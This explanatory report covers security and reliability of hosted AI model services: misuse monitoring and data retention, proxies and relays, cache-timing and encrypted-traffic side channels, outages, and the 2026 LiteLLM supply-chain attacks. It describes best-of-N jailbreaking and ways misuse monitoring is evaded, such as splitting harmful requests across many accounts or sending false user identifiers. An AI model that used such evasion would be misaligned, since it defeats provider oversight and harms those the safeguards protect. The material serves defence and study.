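Some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. If each has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 92%. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites this technique, as well as spying and extortion campaigns spread over many requests, as reasons for keeping text. Keeping text also lets the provider search old traffic for a trick it has only just learned about.

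Stored conversations are also a privacy risk. *Clio* (2024) introduced Anthropic's method for studying them without staff reading them. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions, discards groups with too few conversations or users, and summarises the rest. Another model grades each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. An analyst might learn that many people are asking for help with fake reviews without learning who those people are.

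*CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from Clio's output despite these protections. The minimum group size also limits Clio's ability to find misuse. *CLIOPATRA* gives the example of dropping groups with fewer than 50 conversations, so three people developing a new kind of malware might never appear in the results. Clio is suited to finding widespread patterns, and the provider has to examine particular accounts to find a group that small.

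### Linking accounts

In the fourth kind of monitoring, providers look for accounts with a common owner. Two accounts may share a payment card, a network address or a device. They may also start and stop at the same times, or one may continue a task where another left off. None of these signs is conclusive, because thousands of students share a university's network address and one company card may pay for many unrelated projects. Accounts that match on several signs are more suspicious. Providers can use the same evidence to look for distillation.

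Linking a user's accounts makes a ban harder to evade. OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, which summarises a post by OpenAI.

### What happens after a flag

The mildest response is to block one answer, which does little harm to an innocent user. More serious steps need more evidence. When an account's flags reach a threshold, OpenAI may send it for a deeper automated review and sometimes for human review. It can then add monitoring, or switch the account to a stricter setting in which the model refuses most security requests that could serve both attack and defence. It may also withdraw particular capabilities, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account.

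At Anthropic, staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities, so it keeps suspected images for manual review even when a customer's contract prohibits retention.

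### How long providers keep the text

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store prompts or answers after it has returned the answer. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because they hold other people's confidential information. As of December 2026, the terms differ between OpenAI and Anthropic, and they differ again for customers who use Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets out who handles the data in each case.

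| | OpenAI API | Anthropic's own API | Claude on Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the data | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Normal retention of prompts and answers | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | None by default for most models | Amazon's terms apply |
| Most capable Claude models | Not applicable | 30 days | 30 days, inside Amazon's cloud |
| Zero retention | With approval | With approval, but restricted for the most capable models | Amazon's terms apply |
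| Main exceptions | Legal duties, suspected abuse images, severe risks | Legal duties; flagged content for up to two years | Amazon's terms apply |

Some features have their own retention rules. For example, both companies keep uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and a customer with a zero-retention contract can lose its protection by using such a feature. Anthropic also offers records for the customer's compliance staff, including transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' machines, and stores them for six years unless the customer has set a different period.

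Providers can keep some data even under a zero-retention contract. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers for customers with these contracts. OpenAI can notify a customer in writing that certain models are no longer eligible for zero retention, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

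Legal duties override the normal deletion periods at both companies. A court can order a provider to preserve its logs, so text may be kept long after the customer expected it to be deleted. A US court made such an order against OpenAI in 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case. These orders have little effect on text the provider never stored, which is one reason customers with confidential material care whether a provider deletes text after 30 days or never stores it.

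### What zero retention hides from the provider

The provider can still screen each request from a zero-retention customer and count the tokens, but it can't reread the text afterward. If an attacker splits a harmful project into 40 innocent-looking questions over two weeks, each one passes screening and nobody can later piece them together. The provider may see from stored classifier results that an account is flagged repeatedly, but a reviewer has no text to read and so can't tell whether the user is an attacker or a toxicologist.

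Anthropic decided that this was too risky for its strongest models. From June 2026 it required 30 days' data retention for them, even from organisations with zero-retention contracts. Many regulated companies found that hard to accept. In August OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). In September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

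OpenAI and Anthropic both let the customer store the text in its own cloud account while the provider's automated systems search it for patterns across requests. They differ in who learns of a problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives an alert's category and severity, but not the text, and can use these to decide whether to act. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the flags go to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

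Anthropic's arrangement works well against stolen credentials or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to stop these too. It works less well if the customer is the one misusing the model, since the customer would be investigating itself. Limiting the scheme to eligible organisations reduces this risk but does not remove it. In both schemes, the provider's software still reads the text. The provider promises that its employees will not read it, which may or may not satisfy a customer's confidentiality rules.

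### Many people behind one account

A proxy weakens every method that depends on knowing who sent a request. Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, 1,000 people reach the provider through one account and together send 100,000 requests a day. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% now flags about 100 harmless requests on that account every day, give or take about ten. If one person sends 20 harmful requests, the total rises to about 120, which is only somewhat higher than usual. With their own account, that person would have stood out at once, because a harmless user gets one false flag every ten days on average. If the provider suspends the shared account, it also cuts off the 999 innocent people using it.

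A relay with many accounts can cause the opposite problem. If it spreads one customer's requests over 200 accounts, the 20 harmful ones may each go through a different account, so no account reaches the threshold of three flags. The customer may not know this is happening, because the relay may rotate accounts just to stay within rate limits.

Monitoring also depends on the format of the requests. OpenAI's monitor for unwanted agent actions can't link certain requests that carry no lasting conversation identifier, so it checks each one alone and can't pause the conversation. It doesn't cover Astra in Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's API formats. A proxy that translates between formats can therefore change how much the provider can monitor, even if its operator doesn't intend to.

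Providers have a partial remedy. OpenAI lets a business that serves many people attach a "safety identifier" to each request, so that OpenAI can act against one end user without affecting the rest. Anthropic has user profiles, which hold information about a customer's own customers. Both work only if the proxy labels its users honestly. An employer has good reason to do so, because the labels protect its account from one employee's misconduct. But accurate labels would reveal that a grey-market relay was reselling access, so it could send the same identifier for everyone or invent a new one for each request.

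The proxy's operator knows which credential each person used, and often their name, network address and payment details. Unless the proxy runs on special hardware that blocks the operator's access, the operator can match these to the full text of each exchange. If a user divides a project among several providers through the same proxy, the operator can see the whole project, while each provider sees only its own part. The operator can't see the model's activations or the private reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, but it can connect a series of requests to a person much more easily than the providers can.

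An employer can use this position to investigate a flag. Under OpenAI's terms it may have to do part of the investigation itself, because customers with zero retention are responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. A relay's operator has the same view of its customers but may have no duty to them. The provider's zero-retention contract covers only what the provider stores, so a prompt that disappears from the provider's servers within seconds may remain in a proxy's logs for as long as the operator likes.

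## What goes wrong when many customers share one service?

Customers of a hosted model share processors, caches and network connections, and the provider relies on software to keep one customer separate from another. Problems can arise even when the operator is honest and no key has been stolen. If the separation is imperfect, one customer can learn something about another or even receive another's data. Faults and overloads can also affect many customers at once.

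### Timing leaks from prompt caches

Before a model can answer, it has to process the whole prompt. For each token it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, which it uses when it processes later tokens. In almost all chat models these results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same few thousand tokens, the server can store the results for those tokens and reuse them for the second prompt. This is called prompt caching, and it saves a lot of computation for coding agents, which resend the same long instructions in every round.

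The first token of a response arrives sooner when the prompt is cached, and the sender can measure the difference. If someone sends a prompt for the first time and gets an unusually fast response, another customer may recently have sent a prompt with the same beginning. The risk depends on who shares the cache. A separate cache for each user reveals nothing about other people's prompts, a cache for each organisation can reveal information about a user's prompts to colleagues, and a global cache can reveal it to any customer.

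Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a test for cache sharing in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They used two accounts, a "victim" and an "attacker", and prompts of 5,000 random letters that nobody else was likely to have sent. To produce a likely cache hit, they sent a prompt up to 25 times from the victim's account, then sent one from the attacker's account with the same first 95% but a different ending. To produce a miss, they sent a new prompt. They limited each answer to one token, so that the total response time was the time to the first token, and collected 250 response times for attempted hits and 250 for misses.

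They compared the two sets of times with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let *F*hit(*t*) be the share of likely hits answered within time *t*, and *F*miss(*t*) the same share for misses. The test finds the largest gap between them:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*hit(*t*) − *F*miss(*t*)]

If the accounts don't share a cache, both sets of times come from the same distribution, and any gap between them is due to chance. With 250 times in each set, the probability of a chance gap of at least *D* is roughly exp(−250*D*²). For example, if 60% of likely hits but only 32% of misses arrive within 300 milliseconds, *D* is at least 0.28 and the probability is about three in a billion. Gu and colleagues required a probability below one in 100 million, and used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests on one service. This made false positives very unlikely, but the test could miss a cache with a faint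 effect on timing, as it did with DeepSeek's per-user cache.

Tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024 detected caching at eight. Seven shared a cache among all customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the tests found this sharing only for an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The chat models tested from OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

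Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending global sharing or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

The leak was real but limited, because an attacker has to guess the beginning of someone's prompt and then learns only whether the guess was probably right. Detection worked well for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, but was no better than chance for very short ones. Attempts to extract unknown prompts one token at a time did not work reliably. A single wrong token ruins the attempt, and each guess enters the cache, so a second measurement may detect only the attacker's own request. A standard form with a gap for a name or a diagnosis would be easier to attack, because the attacker already knows most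 of the text. Separate caches for each user prevent the leak with little loss of performance, since strangers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings.

Caching by organisation is reasonably safe if the organisation's owner chooses its members. But strangers who share a relay's account could also share a cache. The relay's own delays would make it harder to tell from response times whether a prompt was cached, and a relay that rotates accounts would split the cache between them.

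### What encrypted traffic reveals

A second leak affects customers whose connections are properly encrypted. TLS hides the content of a message but not its size:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Because answers arrive in small pieces, anyone who can watch the connection sees the size and timing of each piece. If "no" and "unfortunately" each arrive in a separate piece, the second piece is 11 bytes larger. In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues used such differences to reconstruct parts of answers. *Whisper Leak*, a 2025 paper by the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or, instead tries to identify the topic of the customer's question. The observer in their study could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, and does not need to decrypt anything.

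Researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 hosted models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted extra spaces at random so that prompt caching would not distort the timings. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and times of the encrypted pieces, and tested them on 20 versions of the question they had not seen.

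The researchers scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, including models from OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. Two Amazon models and a small Microsoft one had the lowest scores, between 71% and 78%. Message sizes alone were usually enough to identify the topic.

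McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well this would work if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. The precision figure is uncertain because it rests on a test in which the classifier raised no false alarms among at most 11,716 unrelated conversations. Even with that result, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce between two and three false alarms for every 0.2 correct flags, and precision would be about 7%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively. However, an observer who follows one person over many conversations could gather more evidence than the test allowed, and the classifiers improved with more training data.

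They tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was both easy to attack and hard to protect:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat more data |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears in larger steps |
| Inserting dummy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

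Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models tested. But Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent about 18 tokens at a time, and the classifier still found some target conversations without a false alarm.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. McDonald and Bar Or judged that random padding probably removed the practical risk from the attacks then known.

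*NetEcho* (2025) examined seven deployments with defences in place and found the defences ineffective. Its attack uses a language model to reconstruct both the prompt and the answer from traffic patterns, refining its guess step by step, and the paper reports an average success rate of 95%. Padding that hides a topic from one classifier may therefore not protect the conversation from a stronger attack, and someone whose safety depends on secrecy should not rely on it.

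A gateway that forwards each piece of an answer as it arrives reproduces the same pattern on its own connection to the customer. It could pad or group the pieces, as long as it did not delay the answer so long that the agent stalled.

### Data sent to the wrong customer

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user information from a cache. The servers reused a pool of connections to the cache for different users. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it, even if that request was for a different user. Usually the data was of the wrong type and the server returned an error, but if the type matched,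 the server accepted the other user's data as valid.

The bug became serious at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when OpenAI made a change that caused many more cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people saw the data, because they had to open a particular email or account page during that time.

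OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that day because of the leaked conversation titles, and discovered the payment leak only when it investigated. It could not rule out a few earlier leaks. Most of the corrupted replies looked like ordinary server errors and the rest looked like valid data, which helps explain the delay. OpenAI then added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it, and improved its logging to detect such mix-ups. Any gateway that reuses connections or caches answers for many people needs the same check.

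### Faults that degraded answers

A service can also give worse answers without leaking anything or appearing to fail. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three such faults, which overlapped:

| Fault | Began | Anthropic corrected it | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
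| Corrupted text | 25 August | 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| Errors in choosing the next token | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for other models |

In the first case, Anthropic's routing software sent some short requests to servers configured for very long prompts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this much more common. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the software tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server.

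The second fault sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word or computer code might have an obvious syntax error.

The third was in the step where the server picks the next token. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the server chooses at random among the most likely ones. Because the model is spread over many chips, the server used a fast approximate method to find these tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until Anthropic removed the workaround. The error appeared only with certain batch sizes, which can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is handling. This may be one reason the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

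Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month, about three weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for that fault, about eight days to correct the corrupted text, and nine to 18 days to withdraw the token-selection code from the two models that showed signs of trouble.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. The early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Its tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. On a test of 500 questions where the model normally scores 80%, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points from one run to the next. If misrouting affects 0.8% of requests and halves the model's chance of answering those correctly, the average score falls by only 0.3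 points, which is too small to stand out from chance variation. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, the score would fall by 6.4 points, but only a test run during that hour on the servers customers were using would detect the drop. Anthropic has since committed to running quality tests continuously on its live systems.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because engineers could not freely read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Such rules protect customers, but they make it harder to find out why a customer got a bad answer.

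Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its customers had no direct way to check this, and if they used a relay, it may also have substituted a cheaper model.

### When a service goes down

Short outages are common. On 23 November 2026, errors affected all of Anthropic's current models for 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). An earlier incident, on 26 and 27 March, took almost ten hours to resolve. *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that a slow internal network had disrupted communication between parts of its serving system.

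On 3 September 2026, three major providers had outages at the same time, which Walker called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). Claude began returning errors at about 13:23 UTC and Grok at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, followed at 14:43. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed a routing error after 34 minutes, but errors returned later. Claude's problems ended at 16:16, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

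The failures caused errors in Anthropic's website, API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, so programs that other companies had built on the API were exposed too. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) reported problems with fifteen OpenAI services. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints from US users about ChatGPT alone.

SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners". Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem without naming an outside supplier. The apology suggests that competing companies may depend on the same computing centres, but no public information confirmed that the three outages had a common cause. CircleID points out that separate failures at the same time can disrupt a customer as much as a shared one.

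### How far a gateway helps

Failover, a gateway's switch to another model when one fails, works well only if the two models rarely fail at the same time. If each of two providers is unavailable 0.5% of the time, a customer who depends on one loses about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together only 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. On 3 September, Anthropic and OpenAI both had problems for at least 34 minutes, more than twice that yearly figure, although some requests still succeeded. One coincidence does not prove that the providers' failures are linked, but customers should not assume that they are independent.

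Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records that Anthropic's September notice named Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, so a smaller Claude model might still have worked as a backup. In November, the errors also affected the smaller models. Customers can also reach the same model through a different cloud company. During the 2025 misrouting fault, the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. The other two faults did not affect these outside platforms.

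A gateway would probably not have switched to them, though. Failover normally starts when a request returns an error or takes too long, and in 2025 the servers returned responses that looked successful. The gateway's operator would have to test answer quality regularly to catch such a fault.

Redirected traffic can also overload the backup. OpenAI's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT* describes an outage of nearly three hours that began when a management service for one group of servers ran out of memory. Engineers moved the traffic to a healthy group and enlarged that group to handle it. This put more load on the second group's own management service, and that group failed too. OpenAI then had to limit incoming requests. A provider could be overloaded in a similar way if thousands of other companies' gateways switched to it within a few minutes.

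Even when the backup provider has capacity, switching to it has drawbacks for the customer. Instructions written for one model may work less well with another. The new provider has none of the old one's cached prompts, so it must process a long conversation from the beginning. It also receives the customer's text under its own retention terms, which a hospital or bank would need to have approved in advance. A security team vetted for access by one provider can't use that approval with another.

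The gateway can also fail. If it is unavailable 0.1% of the time, it adds almost nine hours of downtime a year to the 13 minutes in the example above, though the total is still much lower than the 44 hours with a single provider. An organisation can reduce this downtime by running several copies of the gateway. It could also give developers a direct route to the provider for emergencies, but that would require putting provider credentials back on their machines.

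## What does an attacker gain by breaking into a gateway?

A gateway stores its provider credentials in one place, so anyone who breaks into it can take all of them at once. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* calls this credential concentration. One gateway may hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Azure and Google's Gemini, along with permission to use other parts of the organisation's cloud account. Some gateways also connect models to internal databases, code repositories and chat systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to a model. An attacker who controls such a gateway may be able to reach those systems too.

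A stolen provider key lets an attacker run models at the victim's expense. With some providers, it also gives access to past conversations, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*. The gateway's budgets don't limit the attacker's usage, because the attacker can send requests directly to the provider. An attacker who stays inside the gateway can also read the traffic and change the answers, as a dishonest operator could.

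LiteLLM can run as a gateway or as a library that developers build into their own programs. Trend Micro points out that the library carries less risk, because the program supplies a key with each request and LiteLLM keeps no central store of keys. Attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM twice in 2026, in March and October.

### The March compromise

The March attack began in another program, Aqua Security's Trivy, an open-source scanner that looks for security flaws in software. In late February, attackers exploited a badly configured automated job in Trivy's GitHub project and stole a credential. Aqua replaced its credentials but missed some, as Otto (2026) reports in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code. The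 scanner still ran and produced its normal report, so its users saw nothing wrong.

LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and packages new versions. Security scanners like Trivy need broad access to whatever they check. The malicious version of Trivy used that access to steal LiteLLM's credential for publishing to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers install Python software.

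On 24 March, the attackers used this credential to upload two malicious releases to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code on GitHub. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. According to *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026), the malicious code in 1.82.7 was in one of the gateway's own files and ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough to put a machine at risk, even if no program used it.

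The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other servers, cryptocurrency wallets and API keys for model providers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. It could also spread to every machine in a server cluster, and it installed a program that checked every 50 minutes for further software to run. Trend Micro found no confirmed case of the attackers spreading the malware through a cluster or using the program to run further software.

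Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, discovered the malware because of a bug in it. He was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor, and the plugin installed LiteLLM automatically. The malware started a new Python process, which ran the malicious file again and started another. According to besthub.dev's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, about 11,000 processes used up the machine's memory within ten minutes, and McMahon traced the crash to LiteLLM. Trend Micro thinks the malware could have run unnoticed for days or weeks without the bug. After a researcher posted a warning on GitHub, 121 hijacked accounts flooded the discussion with meaningless comments, probably to delay the response.

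LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attack did not affect customers who ran the official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway. LiteLLM builds that image from a fixed list of software versions, which did not include the malicious ones. The attack therefore mainly threatened developers' machines, build pipelines and gateways that people had installed themselves from PyPI.

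### Conflicting figures for March

Estimates of how long the malicious releases were available range from about 40 minutes to about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. This figure is more reliable than LiteLLM's estimate of about 40 minutes, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and has the records, while LiteLLM was still investigating when it wrote its notice. The *Incident Report* also puts the first user report at 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so LiteLLM's figure would mean that PyPI removed the releases before anyone had reported them. PyPI's figure fits the estimate of at least two hours in The Record's *Supply chain attack hits widely-used AI package, risks impacting thousands of companies* and Trend Micro's estimate of about three.

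PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions, or about 780 a minute. Besthub.dev reports 46,996 in 46 minutes, or about 1,020 a minute, so its lower total may cover a shorter part of the same attack. PyPI compared its count with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute and concluded that 40% to 50% of installations fetch whichever version is newest.

The number of downloads can exceed the number of victims, because one build pipeline may install the same package many times a day. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) suggests that hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded the releases, which can't be right if PyPI counted only about 119,000 downloads in total.

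The number of affected organisations is harder to establish. In August, the security company CloudSEK listed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines, and SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* named Nvidia, Samsung and Volkswagen among them. CloudSEK described these as "reconstructed exposure" and warned that a listing did not prove attackers had got in or stolen anything. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) then found that the 434,000 were captured files from build systems, and that 95% of the organisations had been exposed before the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared. That would leave only about 125 that could have been first exposed through LiteLLM. SecurityWeek added a correction saying that Trivy was the likely cause.

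Two weeks after SOCRadar's report, Australian police charged two men in Perth with a combined 14 offences over their alleged part in TeamPCP. Investigators estimated that the group had compromised more than 1,000 organisations, exposed over 500,000 credentials and stolen at least 300 gigabytes of data (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Those totals cover the whole campaign, including the attacks on Trivy and other tools. An FBI official quoted by Otto said only that the group had "potentially compromised" the organisations.

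None of these figures counts organisations harmed through LiteLLM itself. CloudSEK, SOCRadar, G DATA, Trend Micro and Wiz all sell security products, so they benefit when a threat looks large. LiteLLM had the opposite incentive when it estimated how long its malicious releases had been available.

### The October compromise

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account of the second attack, which followed from LiteLLM's own mistake. On 27 May, LiteLLM published a configuration file on GitHub that contained the master key to a system it used for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the system.

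The agents needed a GitHub credential to propose code changes. LiteLLM had given them one from its GitHub organisation owner's account, which allowed full control of every project. GitHub requires two-factor authentication when the owner creates this kind of credential, but not when it is used, even for sensitive changes. The attacker copied the agents' credential and used it to run automated jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' credentials. In LiteLLM's other internal systems, the attacker searched mainly for keys to model providers.

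A new release normally needed one engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker had two engineers' credentials and used one for each step. The relaxed rule made this easier, but Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the owner's credential to remove the original rule.

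On 21 October, LiteLLM's official pipeline built version 1.107.0 from the attacker's code and signed it. PyPI users could install it for about an hour and three quarters. The infected Docker images stayed up for almost an hour longer, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images during that time. Unlike the March releases, this one therefore reached users of the official gateway image, and its malware took provider keys from the gateway's database.

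*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. Wiz linked this to LLMjacking, which means using stolen credentials to access a language model that someone else pays for. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

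LiteLLM had begun signing its Docker images after the March attack so that users could check where the images came from. That check would not have warned anyone in October, because a valid signature shows that the official pipeline built a release, and the attacker controlled the pipeline.

### Attacks on running gateways

Attackers can also break into a gateway whose software is genuine. To see how they try, Wiz spent 90 days running honeypots for LiteLLM and several other AI programs. Honeypots are decoy servers that record what intruders do.

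One attack used a faulty login check in the part of LiteLLM that connects models to tools. The check failed open, meaning that it let requests through when it couldn't confirm a credential. If a credential was invalid, the program created an unrestricted user record instead of returning an error, so any made-up credential gave full access to the tools. Wiz had discovered this flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-59822, earlier in the year. Intruders on the honeypots used it to probe which models were available.

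A second flaw, CVE-2026-42271, allowed command injection, which means an outsider can make a server run commands they choose. LiteLLM lets users test a tool's settings before saving them, and the test ran whatever command the settings contained without checking it. Intruders used this to install a cryptocurrency miner and made the test appear to succeed. They then deleted the installation files while the miner kept running in memory, which left little on the disk for an investigator to find.

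CISA added this flaw in June to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Combined with a flaw in Starlette, a web component, it lets someone run commands without logging in. Wiz reports that other researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks of this kind.

Some intruders got into honeypots without exploiting a flaw, by using LiteLLM's default master key, which had been left unchanged. They then asked the model to identify itself, and the answer helped them decide whether to steal the provider key, use up the victim's allowance or move on. Other intruders, once inside, read the master key from the running program's memory because it was not in any file on disk. Encrypting stored keys does not prevent this, since a working gateway has to hold them in memory in usable form.

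The honeypots show which methods attackers use, but not how often they succeed against real companies. Wiz chose the settings on its decoys, so attacks using the default key do not show how many organisations have left it unchanged. CISA's listing is independent evidence that attackers have used the command-injection flaw elsewhere.

### Which defences would have worked?

The table compares six defences with the attacks above. In the two middle columns, some defences would have worked at LiteLLM or Aqua, and others only at the organisations that installed the releases.

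| Defence | March release | October release | Attacks on running gateways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing closed | No effect | No effect | Stops the false logins |
| Narrow permissions | Reduce the loss | Would probably have blocked the release | Reduce the loss |
| Short-lived credentials | Would probably have blocked the upload | Reduce the loss | Little help while the intruder remains |
| Fixed versions and delayed updates | Protect users | Protect users | No effect, and can delay repairs |
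| Outbound limits | Block the theft | Block the theft | Block some attacks |
| Complete key replacement | Would probably have prevented it | Would have prevented it | Ends the use of stolen keys |

Permissions mattered most in October. LiteLLM's agents only had to propose changes, so an account limited to that task would have been enough. The attacker first tried to use the normal approval process to redirect the release pipeline, but failed because few people could approve such a change. The attacker needed the owner's credential to switch that restriction off. With a limited account, the attacker might still have run jobs that exposed some secrets, but probably could not have published a release. Gateway operators can apply the same principle by giving each provider key access only to the models it needs and setting a spending cap at the provider.

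The credential stolen from LiteLLM in March was long-lived, so the attackers didn't have to use it on the day they stole it. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, a system that issues a new, short-lived credential for each release. LiteLLM adopted it after the attack. Trusted Publishers would have made the March upload much harder, though malware running inside the release job could still have stolen a new credential and used it immediately. The system didn't protect against the October attack, because the attacker used the official pipeline.

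Short-lived credentials also help organisations that install a malicious release. In October, a cloud credential that lasted an hour would usually have expired before the attacker tested it, while a key replaced weekly would usually still have worked. But an intruder who remains inside the gateway can keep collecting new credentials.

Dependencies are the outside packages a program relies on. An organisation pins them by naming the exact versions it will accept, preferably with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A version label is weaker protection because whoever controls a project can point its labels at different code, as happened with Trivy. PyPI also suggests waiting, for example, three days before installing any new release. That would have protected users in both March and October, since PyPI withdrew the malicious versions within three hours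 each time.

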